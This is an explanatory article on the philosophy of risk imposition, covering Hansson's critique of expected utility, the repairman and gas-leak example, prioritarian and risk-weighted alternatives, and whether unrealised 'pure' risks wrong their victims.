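# The ethics of imposing risk on others: rights against risk, the exemption problem and hypothetical retrospection

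## What makes imposing a risk a problem for ethics?

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with acts that may or may not cause harm. Its central topic is risk imposition, which means exposing someone else to a chance of harm, as drivers do to pedestrians and chemical plant owners do to people who live nearby. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), introduces the difficulty with two acts on top of a high building. One person throws a brick down on somebody, and another throws a brick down without first checking that nobody is below.

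Most people would judge these acts differently, and Hansson argues that a calculation of probabilities does not obviously explain why. The difference cannot lie only in the aimed brick's greater chance of hitting someone. Suppose the first thrower has poor aim and a 1 in 50 chance of hitting, while the second throws blindly from above a busy pavement and has the same chance of hitting somebody. Even if the injury would also be the same, the first thrower is trying to hurt a person, while the second is careless. The careless thrower also seems to be at fault even if the brick lands on bare ground.

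Hansson, of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, set out his argument in a 2003 article and in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He added a method for making decisions in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) and wrote a book on the subject, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). The literature has grown since 2007, when he wrote that ethics was "virtually silent on risk and uncertainty". Van de Poel (2025) refers to a considerable literature on the ethics and philosophy of risk, including Hansson's work.

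### Risk, expected utility and uncertainty

In everyday speech a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Technical writers use the word in several narrower senses, which Hansson distinguishes using the example of smoking. In "lung cancer is a risk that smokers run", the word means the unwanted event. In "smoking is a major health risk", it means the cause. When a doctor puts the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life at 50 per cent, it means a probability. Professional risk analysts, who assess the hazards of reactors and chemicals, usually mean an expected value: the probability of the unwanted event multiplied by some measure of how bad it is, often the number of deaths. Decision theorists use "risk" to describe the situation of someone who has to decide and knows the probabilities.

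Risk analysts' use of "risk" to mean expected value is fairly new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected values go back to the 17th century, but the practice of calling them "risk" began with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. Some analysts now regard this as the only correct use of the word.

Expected utility applies the same arithmetic to outcomes of every kind, good and bad. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

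EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A lottery ticket with an even chance of a prize worth 10 units and an even chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. Risk analysts apply it to lives as well as prizes. If every death counts equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die amounts to one expected death. Hansson points out that the analyst therefore treats it as equivalent to the certain death of one person. Someone who calls these "the same risk" has taken a position on a moral question, perhaps without noticing. A small chance of a catastrophe arguably deserves more weight than this calculation gives it.

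The rule has defenders outside risk analysis. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, starts from Bishop Butler's remark that probability is the guide of life and asks how it should guide us. Wedgwood writes that in the three centuries since Butler, theorists have devised "just one plausible answer", which is that we should be guided by some kind of expectation of some kind of value. He wants to combine this idea with ethical theory, and accepting it does not commit him to the view that only consequences matter.

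This arithmetic requires probabilities, which people seldom know. Decision theorists speak of a decision under risk when the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and of a decision under uncertainty when the agent does not know them or knows them only roughly ("the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.1 and 0.4"). On a strict reading, hardly any decisions are made under risk except in games with dice and coins that the players know to be fair. An engineer with long records of how often a component fails can treat the failure rate as known, but cannot treat an expert's estimate for a new type of component the same way. When planners treat a real decision as one under risk, they have usually chosen to simplify it.

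The simplification is often sensible, but it can hide what worries the people exposed. Experts have been wrong before. Hansson argues that for someone who lives near a complex installation, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may well be the larger part of the danger, and that no rule of rationality requires anyone to think them infallible. How much doubt a person may set aside also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines that he has carefully checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no and go back to talking about probabilities, because he now has more to lose, even though his evidence has not changed. A brick thrower who is fairly sure that the pavement is clear is in much the same position, but the risk falls on someone else.

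Philosophers often write "risk" as shorthand for "risk or uncertainty", as Hansson himself does where the difference is unimportant.

### Taking a risk and imposing one

The probability and severity of a harm don't tell us who bears the risk or who decided to take it. Risking my own life to make a fortune is morally different from risking somebody else's, even if the odds and the fortune are the same. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* considers it a problem for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the greatest total of good over bad for everyone, that it fails to make this distinction. Some cases fall in between, such as a passenger who knowingly accepts a risk that a driver creates.

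Hansson writes that risks are "taken, run, or imposed", and he suggests that ethicists should pay more attention to the verb "to risk" than to the noun. He sees this difference in part of the debate over nuclear power. Supporters stressed how small the risks were, while opponents questioned the act of risking an improbable calamity at all, an objection that lower risk estimates did not answer. Hansson leaves open whether a person risks an outcome only by making it more probable or also by contributing causally to it, and whether anyone can risk something that they had no means of knowing about.

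There is also a practical reason to consider the act of exposure as well as the injuries, since those who impose a risk may never learn whom they have harmed. In one of Hansson's examples, 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises the incidence of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 of them fall ill, of whom about ten would have fallen ill anyway. The chemical causes the other five or so cases, but nobody can tell which they are. If the disease is a common one, even the increase can be undetectable. A rise in lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent also means five more patients, but among 1,000 people it is indistinguishable from random variation. Someone who found fault only when a victim could be identified would overlook both cases.

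### The division of labour between ethics and decision theory

Moral philosophers have mostly worked with examples in which everyone knows what will happen. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one, and the reader is meant to take both outcomes as certain. In *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, Erman and Möller (2018) call the assumption behind this habit the "division-of-labour premise". On this premise, ethicists judge outcomes that are certain and fully described, and decision theorists then combine these judgements with probabilities to work out what it is rational to do. For instance, once ethicists have settled the values of two outcomes X and Y, decision theorists can work out the value of an even chance of X or Y without further moral information.

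Hansson thinks this picture is so conventional that people seldom state it, and he calls it "grossly misleading". His main objection, which he puts most clearly in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, is that some moral questions arise only in the uncertain situation, and not in any of the definite courses of events that might follow from it. Throwing a brick carelessly raises such a question. If the uncertainty is replaced with certainty, the ethicist has to judge either a throw on to ground known to be empty, which is harmless, or a throw that is known to be going to hit someone, which is an assault. Neither throw is careless, because a person who knows what will happen cannot be careless about it. The decision theorist does consider the careless throw, but has only criteria of rationality with which to judge it, so neither of them judges the wrong of imposing the risk.

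Hansson also questions whether we should derive our judgements about risks from our judgements about certain outcomes. That division of labour makes sense if the judgements about certain outcomes are the reliable ones, but he finds no good reason to believe they always are. In many contexts, people have more experience of uncertain prospects than of certain ones. Two people could also agree about every certain outcome and still reasonably disagree about the uncertain prospects. He would rather adjust the two sets of judgements to each other, with neither fixed in advance.

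A defender of the division of labour can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. If it matters that the thrower did not look, or that the person below never agreed, these facts can go into the description of each outcome before anyone weighs the outcomes by their probabilities. In the 2012 version of his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson allowed, in a parenthesis, that outcomes might be defined widely enough to include every relevant moral consideration. In the 2022 revision he narrows this concession. He accepts that outcomes can include intentions and infringements of rights, but denies that this would cover the morality of risk-taking as such, since that is not among the "inherent properties of any of the potential outcomes".

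The later position may be too strong. Whatever happens after the careless throw, the thrower did not look, and a decision theorist can include that fact in every outcome and attach a penalty to it. But the size of the penalty will depend on how likely the brick was to hit anyone and on whether the people below had agreed to be there, so whoever sets it must first judge the ethics of imposing that risk. The calculation can still be used despite Hansson's objection, but only after an ethicist has made the judgement that the division of labour was supposed to make unnecessary. This is consistent with the conclusion of Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of theories that do not judge acts by consequences alone, but that other versions are harder to accommodate, so the framework is not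 necessarily neutral between moral views.

Erman and Möller share Hansson's rejection of the premise but doubt that the criticism has force against every moral theory. Their example is classical hedonism, which holds that the right act is the one that in fact brings about the most happiness, however likely or unlikely that happiness was. One can object that nobody could apply this standard when choosing. Erman and Möller answer that philosophers dispute whether a moral theory has to guide action at all. That answer may protect the hedonist's theory from refutation, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to impose a risk.

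### The mixture appraisal problem

Hansson turned these doubts into a test for any moral theory. The test starts with a theory T that appraises actions or their outcomes when their relevant properties are definite and known. The appraisals may be of any moral kind, such as forbidden, permitted, required, good or better than some alternative. The mixture appraisal problem is to determine how T, or a suitably generalised version of it, appraises a probabilistic mixture of these actions or outcomes, such as an act that will turn out as A with probability p and as B with probability 1 − p. Hansson also states a more general version for cases in which the properties are not settled beforehand and probabilities may be unavailable.

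The difficulty of the problem depends on the form of T's appraisals. Utilitarian appraisals are numbers, so one can take a weighted average of them. An ethics of rights or duties mostly yields verdicts such as "forbidden" and "permitted", which cannot be weighted and averaged. Common judgements about particular cases do not suggest an easy rule either. Throwing a brick without looking and driving through a town can each turn out harmless or deadly, yet the first is wrong and nearly everyone permits the second. The two acts differ in the probability of harm, but also in their purpose, the care that the agent takes and how the people at risk benefit from the practice.

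The argument appears in the literature under three names. In 2003 Hansson wrote of the extension problem, the whole task of extending moral theories to acts whose outcomes nobody can determine beforehand; appraising mixtures was one approach to that task. In 2004 he used the name "causal dilution problem". This label is slightly awkward because, as he noted at the time, causes are also diluted when many people each contribute a little to one result, which he was not discussing. In the 2013 book he calls it the mixture appraisal problem and discusses it in the chapter *Difficulties for Moral Theories*.

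Hansson believes that none of the main moral theories solves the problem, partly because of how the question is posed. The question leads us to derive our judgment of a mixture of possible outcomes from our judgments of the individual outcomes. He would replace it with what he calls the exemption problem: if everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, when do stronger reasons override that right? Utilitarians have less reason to change the question, because expected utility gives them an answer whenever they can assign probabilities and values to the outcomes.

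## Can expected value tell us which risks may be imposed?

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences. When an act could turn out in several ways, they have to decide which consequences to count. Some utilitarians count only those that actually follow, while others count all those that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

### Judging an act by what actually happens

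Actualism is the view that the utility of an uncertain act is the utility of the outcome that actually occurs. Hansson illustrates it with an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50 per cent risk that the bridge will collapse. She leaves the bridge as it is, and the transport crosses safely. An actualist must conclude that she acted rightly, but that the same decision on the same evidence would have been wrong if the bridge had fallen.

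Most people would call the engineer reckless in both cases. An actualist can partly accommodate this view by saying that her act was right but she deserves blame for taking the chance. Hansson's more serious objection is that actualism gives her no guidance, since she cannot know beforehand whether the bridge will hold. Classical hedonism faces the same objection. According to *Risk Ethics*, even someone who accepts actualism for judging past decisions needs another theory for making future ones.

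### The long-run argument for expected utility

Utilitarians usually use expected utility as that other theory. On this view, if reinforcing the bridge would remove the danger, the engineer should reinforce it whenever doing so would lose less than half as much utility as a collapse. She can work this out before the transport leaves.

The usual argument for the rule is that following it is a fairly safe way to get the best results in the long run. In Hansson's example, a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With numbers this large, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance that more people would die in a year with compulsory belts than in a year with optional ones is less than 1 in 10,000.

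The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* explains how the laws of large numbers support the long-run argument for using expected value. If someone repeats the same gamble many times in independent trials, the average result will very probably be close to the expected value of one trial. The entry also lists several objections. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the options differ each time. Trials are often not independent, since a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail by helping resistant bacteria to spread. Even when the average is very likely to be close to the expected value, this is not certain.

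Hansson applies the objection about repetition to accidents. Suppose someone must choose between a 0.001 probability of an event that will kill 50 people and a 0.1 probability of an event that will kill one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so expected utility favours the first option if every death counts equally. But good and bad luck cannot even out in a single choice, and nobody knows beforehand whether the option with fewer expected deaths will lead to fewer deaths. Hansson concludes that in such a case, considered alone, there is no compelling reason to maximise expected utility. This removes one argument for the first option but does not show that the option is wrong. The first option is also more likely to cause no deaths (99.9 per cent against 90), and many people would choose it for that reason.

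A defender can reply that few decisions need to be considered alone. A regulator who applies one rule to all decisions about car safety equipment can expect luck to cancel out across the whole group, even if each kind of failure is rare. Hansson accepts this, and adds that a larger group of decisions can absorb larger catastrophes. But he sees two limits. First, authorities have to divide decisions into manageable groups, and the division affects the results. Officials may give protecting workers from radiation one priority if they group it with other radiation problems, and another if they group it with other workplace problems. Second, some disasters are too large for any group of decisions to absorb. After a nuclear war, there might be no long run in which better luck could make up for the loss. Hansson mentions that the Pentagon nevertheless assigned secret utilities to an accidental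 nuclear strike and to a failure to respond to an attack, as a basis for building its command and control devices.

### Arguments from axioms

Other defences of expected utility do not mention the long run, but start from conditions, or axioms, that a rational person's preferences should satisfy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy their axioms, one can assign utilities to the prizes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences as well, and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a similar theory for preferences among propositions.

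These arguments apply to one choice as much as to a thousand, so the objection about rare events does not affect them. Their weakness is in their premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savage had to assume that, for every possible outcome, some act produces it whatever the state of the world. If total bliss for everyone is a possible outcome, some act must bring it about even when a meteor wipes out the human race. The entry adds that a person whose preferences fit the theory does not necessarily have the utilities and probabilities the theory assigns, because other assignments, combined with other rules, would fit the same preferences.

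The axioms are also open to question. One of them, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the two lotteries are otherwise the same. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described preferences that violate it. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.1 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second implies the reverse. No utilities can fit both preferences, though neither preference seems foolish.

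The axioms leave open how bad the outcomes are. A regulator who considers an accident with 50 deaths to be more than 50 times as bad as an accident with one death can satisfy all of them. In his entry *Risk* for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson also objects that expected utility does not allow anyone to prefer a 1 in 1,000 risk of one death to a 1 in 100,000 risk of 50 deaths, but he makes this conditional on valuing deaths equally and adding them up. Most utilitarians do count deaths this way, but the theorems give them no reason to. *Risk Ethics* reports that supporters of precaution see the rule's lack of extra caution as a disadvantage, while others see it as useful protection against costly over-cautiousness.

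Hansson also grants that these objections may not count against utilitarianism itself. A utilitarian could in principle evaluate uncertain acts by another rule, such as maximin, which selects the act whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

### The repairman and the neighbours

Hansson's strongest case against the rule concerns who bears the risk. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and someone has to decide immediately what to do. Only one available repairman can stop the leak. If he goes in, he runs a 0.9 risk of dying in an explosion just after finishing the work. Releasing the gas into the environment instead would put him in no particular danger, but would expose each of 10,000 people nearby to a 0.001 risk of dying from poisoning.

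If the repairman goes in, the expected number of deaths is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the factory releases the gas, it is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Maximising expected utility therefore means sending him in. Hansson accepts that this is also a fairly safe way to minimise the actual number of deaths, but he argues that a rational person may still refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating him unfairly and infringing his rights.

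Hansson claims only that a refusal may be rational, but the example is still difficult for him. The neighbours also have rights, and releasing the gas puts 10,000 people at risk without asking them and will probably kill about ten. Even if the repairman is entitled to stay outside, the factory may not be entitled to release the gas.

In the encyclopedia entry, Hansson uses a case with closer totals. One option exposes one person to a 0.9 risk of death, and the other exposes each of 100 people to a 0.01 risk. The table compares the two cases, assuming that risks to different people are independent.

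| Option | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send in the repairman | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Release the gas near 10,000 people | 0.001 | 10 | about 0.005% |
| Expose one person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Expose 100 people | 0.01 | 1 | about 37% |

Maximizing expected utility requires exposing the one person in both cases. With 100 people, though, spreading the risk adds only a tenth of an expected death and makes it more likely that everyone will survive. This version better supports Hansson's claim that a rational agent may refuse to concentrate the risk, because the agent accepts so little extra loss of life for the sake of fairness.

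The assumption of independence also matters at the factory. Suppose the neighbours' survival depended entirely on the wind, so that releasing the gas had a 0.001 chance of killing all 10,000 and a 0.999 chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths would still be 10, but the long-run argument would give the factory no reason to send in the repairman unless the factory treated the decision as one of many.

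### Adding up gains and losses across people

Expected utility favours sending in the repairman because it adds up different people's risks and benefits without regard to whose they are. A large enough gain for one person can therefore justify any loss to another. Hansson's example is a polluting industry in Sweden. Its total economic benefit to the Swedish population is greater than the total risk to health, so it passes a standard risk-benefit analysis. But the people who live nearby bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the benefit. By contrast, a person who accepts a risk to her own health for higher pay receives the pay herself.

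Philosophers call this complaint the separateness of persons objection. John Rawls put it most famously, writing that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He argued that utilitarians take a principle suited to one individual, who may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and apply it to society as a whole. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, replies that many utilitarian arguments do not work this way. A utilitarian can start from the claim that each person's welfare matters equally, without treating society as one large individual.

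That reply defends the utilitarian's reasoning but does not address the risk to the Swedish neighbours. In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a concern with unequal outcomes is not enough for a theory to weigh trade-offs within one life differently from trade-offs between lives. A theory can do this if it also counts unfair inequality in people's expected utilities. On this view, it matters not only how many of the neighbours eventually fell ill but also that they had worse prospects than other Swedes.

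### Giving priority to the person at greatest risk

Some consequentialists reject simple addition. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. In *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, Rabinowicz considers how far this view is compatible with John Harsanyi's theorem, which John Broome later reformulated. The theorem implies that, under seemingly mild assumptions, the overall utility of an uncertain prospect is the sum of its utilities for individuals.

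Whether priority helps the repairman depends on when we measure how badly off people are. If we measure it ex post, by how each person fares in the final outcome, a dead repairman is exactly as badly off as a dead neighbour whose life was otherwise alike. Let g(life) and g(death) be the values of surviving and dying after adjustment for priority. Increasing anyone's chance of survival by d adds d × [g(life) − g(death)] to the expected total, whatever that chance was before, so the comparison at the factory is still 0.9 deaths against 10.

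Stefánsson's *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (2023) defends the principle that, if two people are alike in every other morally relevant respect, it is better to increase the survival chance of the one who is more likely to die. Stefánsson argues that this principle supports plausible moral judgements that prioritarianism and other standard ex post views cannot accommodate.

A prioritarian could instead measure how badly off people are ex ante, by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a person's prospects is the square root of their chance of survival, so that a given loss matters more to someone whose chance is already low. Exposing one person to a 0.9 risk then reduces total value by 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68. Exposing 100 people to a 0.01 risk each reduces it by 100 × (1 − √0.99), or about 0.50, so spreading the risk is better.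 Releasing the gas reduces it by 10,000 × (1 − √0.999), or about 5.0, so the repairman should still go in. A prioritarian can therefore accept Hansson's objection when sparing one person adds a tenth of an expected death and reject it when sparing one person adds nine. A prioritarian who gave much more priority to the worse off would spare the repairman as well, but would have to treat his danger as worse than about ten expected deaths.

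### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes to change the rule itself. As Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, explains, Buchak's book challenges the assumption that an ideally rational person is neutral towards risk. She allows people to decide how much weight to give to what happens in the worse cases. For an act with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, her formula for risk-weighted expected utility is:

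REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r(p) is lower than p, so the possibility of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility*, the formula can accommodate Allais's preferences. Critics worry that people who follow it will make plans they later have reason to abandon and will sometimes reject free information.

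Buchak's rule can allow for extra caution about disasters, even if every death counts equally, but only if r gives enough weight to very small probabilities. Suppose r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), so that a bad outcome with probability q gets a weight of √q. A 1 in 1,000 risk of one death then counts as about 0.03 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 risk of 50 deaths counts as about 0.16. The second risk is worse under this rule, although it has half as many expected deaths. With the milder function r(p) = p², each risk would count as about twice its expected deaths, so the first would be worse.

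The rule does not help the repairman, because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes but not to the people who are in the worst position. The worst outcomes at the factory are those in which the gas kills far more than ten neighbours, so someone who cares especially about avoiding them has even more reason to send him in. Hansson's complaints about disasters and about unfairness to individuals therefore need different remedies.

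### Are our intuitions about concentrated risk reliable?

A consequentialist can also question the intuition that the repairman deserves special protection. He is easy to picture, whereas nobody can say which of the neighbours would die. Hansson notes that societies spend much more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventive measures that would save the same number of unidentified people. He admits that defending this ethically is "not a trivial task", since the suffering seems to be equal. He suggests that we may have stronger duties to people we have some relationship with, and that only unidentified people lack such a claim on us. But this would not distinguish the repairman from the neighbours, since the factory could list all 10,000 of them. If there is a relevant difference, it must be the size of the risk that each person faces.

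In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal asks whether fairness requires us to protect people simply because they are at high risk. Eyal gives the example of HIV policy, where some preventive measures, such as male circumcision, are more cost-effective than antiretroviral treatment. Spending the whole budget on prevention would save more people, but it would leave those who already have HIV without hope. Anyone who finds this unfair has to explain why the current patients' higher risk should outweigh the larger number of people who would otherwise become infected.

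The intuitions about fairness and disasters are also difficult to satisfy together. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for balancing individual risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. If one person has a 1/2 risk of dying and another has an independent 1/4 risk, the probability that both die is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Evening out the risks at 3/8 each keeps the expected number of deaths at 0.75 but raises the probability that both die to 9/64, or about 14 per cent.

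Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict need not arise when risks are linked. Two people could each face a 3/8 risk of death under an arrangement that rules out both dying, which would make their risks more equal and remove the worst outcome. If the risks are independent, however, anyone who criticises expected utility for ignoring both fairness and disasters has to decide which matters more.

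Studies of people's judgements give some support to each side. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N people with independent risks of 1/N for each of them. Most participants showed an aversion to catastrophes rather than a preference for equity. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, found that people considered the distribution of deaths as well as their number, and that both prospects and final outcomes affected their judgements of fairness. The first study has little bearing on the repairman's case, because its certain victim was unidentified, while he is a known person facing a very high risk. Such disagreement is a reason for caution about intuitions, but defenders of expected utility also rely on them when they ask us to accept the independence axiom or to count all deaths equally.

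### Counting fairness as a consequence

Consequentialists who accept the intuition can keep expected utility by counting fairness as part of the outcome. The economist Peter Diamond raised the underlying problem in 1967. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to a single dose of medicine, and it would be equally good for either to receive it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the dose to one of them, but both options have the same expected utility.

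Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, responds by letting the value of what happens depend on what could have happened. Going without medicine after losing a fair toss is a different outcome from going without it after never having had a chance, and the second outcome can be worse. Stefánsson extends Jeffrey's decision theory to represent this dependence explicitly. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* has a related aim, and combines the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the final distribution in one von Neumann–Morgenstern utility model.

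To apply this approach to the factory, let k be the badness of forcing one person to run a 0.9 risk of death, measured in deaths, ignoring for now any wrong done to the people who face smaller risks. The badness of sending in the repairman is then 0.9 + k, so releasing the gas is better if k is greater than 9.1. In the case with 100 people, spreading the risk is better if k is greater than 0.1. Someone who sets k at 2 will spread the risk among the 100 people but will send the repairman into the factory rather than release the gas. A complete calculation would also include the wrong of exposing each neighbour to a 0.001 risk, and 10,000 such wrongs might outweigh the wrong to the repairman.

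The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such additions make decision theory trivial. If we can redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice seems to violate the theory, no choice will violate it. The calculation with k suggests a partial answer, which is to require the same value of k in all relevantly similar cases. Someone who refuses to impose a 0.9 risk on one person to avoid a tenth of an expected death, but imposes the same risk on another for a smaller reduction in expected deaths, must then point to a moral difference between the cases.

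Hansson would answer, as he does about the careless brick thrower, that the wrong of imposing a risk is not an inherent property of any potential outcome. If the repairman goes in against his will, stops the leak and survives, the outcome is not objectionable in itself. But expected utility may still be able to represent the wrong, because consequentialists have no reason to limit themselves to inherent properties. They can count a broken promise as a bad consequence, even though it is bad only because of something that happened earlier, and they can count the repairman's forced exposure to risk in the same way.

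Hansson's answer does succeed against the division of labour between ethics and decision theory. Once we include k, the probability of 0.9 enters the calculation twice. It determines how much weight the repairman's death gets, and it helps determine how bad it is to have sent him in, even if he survives. So k, like the penalty for the careless throw, has to come from a prior moral judgement about the risk. We can then use expected utility to check that we treat similar cases alike and to show how many expected deaths we accept for the sake of fairness.

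## Is anyone wronged by a risk that never turns into harm?

A woman enters her sleeping housemate's room, loads a revolver with a single bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at the housemate's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. She never does it again, and the housemate never finds out. Bowen (2022) discusses a similar case in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. Philosophers follow Judith Jarvis Thomson in calling this a pure risk, because no harm came of it.

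Nearly everyone thinks the shooter acted wrongly. It is less clear that she wronged her housemate, who woke up no worse off than if nothing had happened. If only injuries can give people a complaint, the right against exposure to risk that Hansson proposes adds nothing to the right not to be injured.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that the victim of such a game would see it as a violation of his rights, not just as something the shooter ought not to have done. No amount of fun for the shooter could justify it. The victim or a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it severely. These are familiar signs that someone has infringed a right, though they don't establish what the right protects.

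### Is exposure to risk itself a harm?

The simplest proposal is that the risk was itself a harm, as Finkelstein (2003) maintains in *Is Risk a Harm?*. Bowen points out that many people think the criminal law may forbid what harms others, that the strength of a right matches the seriousness of the harm it guards against, and that defensive force must be proportionate to the harm it averts. If risk were a harm, these principles would all apply to the shooter unchanged, which would be convenient.

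Finkelstein's argument, as Bowen presents it, starts from people's desire not to be at risk. If getting what one wants is part of living well, the shooter made her housemate's life worse by frustrating that desire. This is so even though the housemate never found out, just as someone's wish for a faithful spouse can go unfulfilled without her knowing.

Bowen replies that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid harm. Suppose Dan wants snow only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow did him no good. Similarly, the housemate was not hurt, so if she wanted to be free of risk only to avoid being hurt, frustrating that desire did not harm her. Bowen allows that some people may want to be free of risk for its own sake. But then the shooter would harm only those people, whereas the game seems equally wrong whoever is asleep in the bed.

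The size of the risk raises a further problem for Finkelstein's proposal. The proposal seems to explain why a larger risk is a greater wrong, since a more probable injury is presumably worse to face. But Bowen imagines two victims, one with a 0.5 risk of electrocution and the other with a 0.25 risk, who both then get the shock. If the shock does 100 units of harm and each risk counts as a harm equal to its expected value, the first victim suffers a total of 150 units and the second 125. Yet the two seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each victim suffers 100. Bowen objects that the same shock would then leave the first victim only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, and the second 75.

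That result is less strange than it sounds. If a lorry crushes two cars, the one that already had a dent loses less value. But the comparison works only if risk itself makes a person worse off, as a dent does a car, and it is hard to see how it does that to someone who slept through the danger.

Maheshwari (2021) argues that the harm view is plausible only in a weaker form, on which imposing a pure risk is wrong when it has harmful consequences such as distress. On this view, a housemate who finds out about the risk and no longer dares to sleep at home has a complaint, but one who never finds out does not. The view also makes the wrong depend on how frightened people are, which may have little to do with the size of the risk. Negligence law gives the ignorant housemate no redress either, because a person exposed to an unreasonable risk must prove actual harm, a rule that Adar and Perry (2022)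 challenge in *Negligence Without Harm*.

### Does risk only measure our ignorance?

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the Perry who co-wrote *Negligence Without Harm*) denies that risk is itself a harm. He thinks talk of risk reflects the limits of what we know. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, Placani and Broadhead distinguish two senses of "risk" that help to explain why. Subjective risk is somebody's degree of belief that a harm will occur, and objective risk is usually the frequency of the harm in some class of cases.

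Neither a degree of belief nor a frequency looks like something that could make a sleeper worse off. The shooter's degree of belief is a fact about the shooter, and Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, disputes the claim that subjective risk can itself be a harm. A frequency is a fact about a class, and the housemate belongs to many classes. One is the class of sleepers fired at after someone spins a six-chambered revolver with one bullet, and about one in six of them is shot. Another includes only the cases where the chamber in line is empty, and none of those sleepers is shot. The second class describes her situation more fully. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

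In the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy injured his hip in a fall, and the hospital failed to diagnose the injury for several days. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of full damages for the chance he had lost. The House of Lords reversed the award. If Perry is right, the boy's hip was either still treatable when he arrived or already beyond help, and the 25 per cent figure reflected only the limits of what anyone could know about it.

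Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, notes that genuinely random processes are an exception, because they would stay unpredictable even to someone who knew everything else. A spun cylinder is probably not one of them. But even if the uncertainty came only from what the shooter didn't know, she still pulled the trigger without knowing which chamber was in line. Bowen mentions the view that what we ought to do depends on the evidence. On the shooter's evidence, she had a one in six chance of killing her housemate and nothing to gain. One can therefore agree with Perry that the housemate suffered no harm and still hold that the shooter wronged her, and would have wronged her more with three bullets in the gun.

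### Risk as a loss of safe options

Oberdiek argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy, by which he means the ability to choose one's own path from an adequate range of worthwhile options. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps in the trap or knows about it, the ground there is no longer safe to walk on. In the same way, people who never learn of a risk imposed on them have still lost a safe option.

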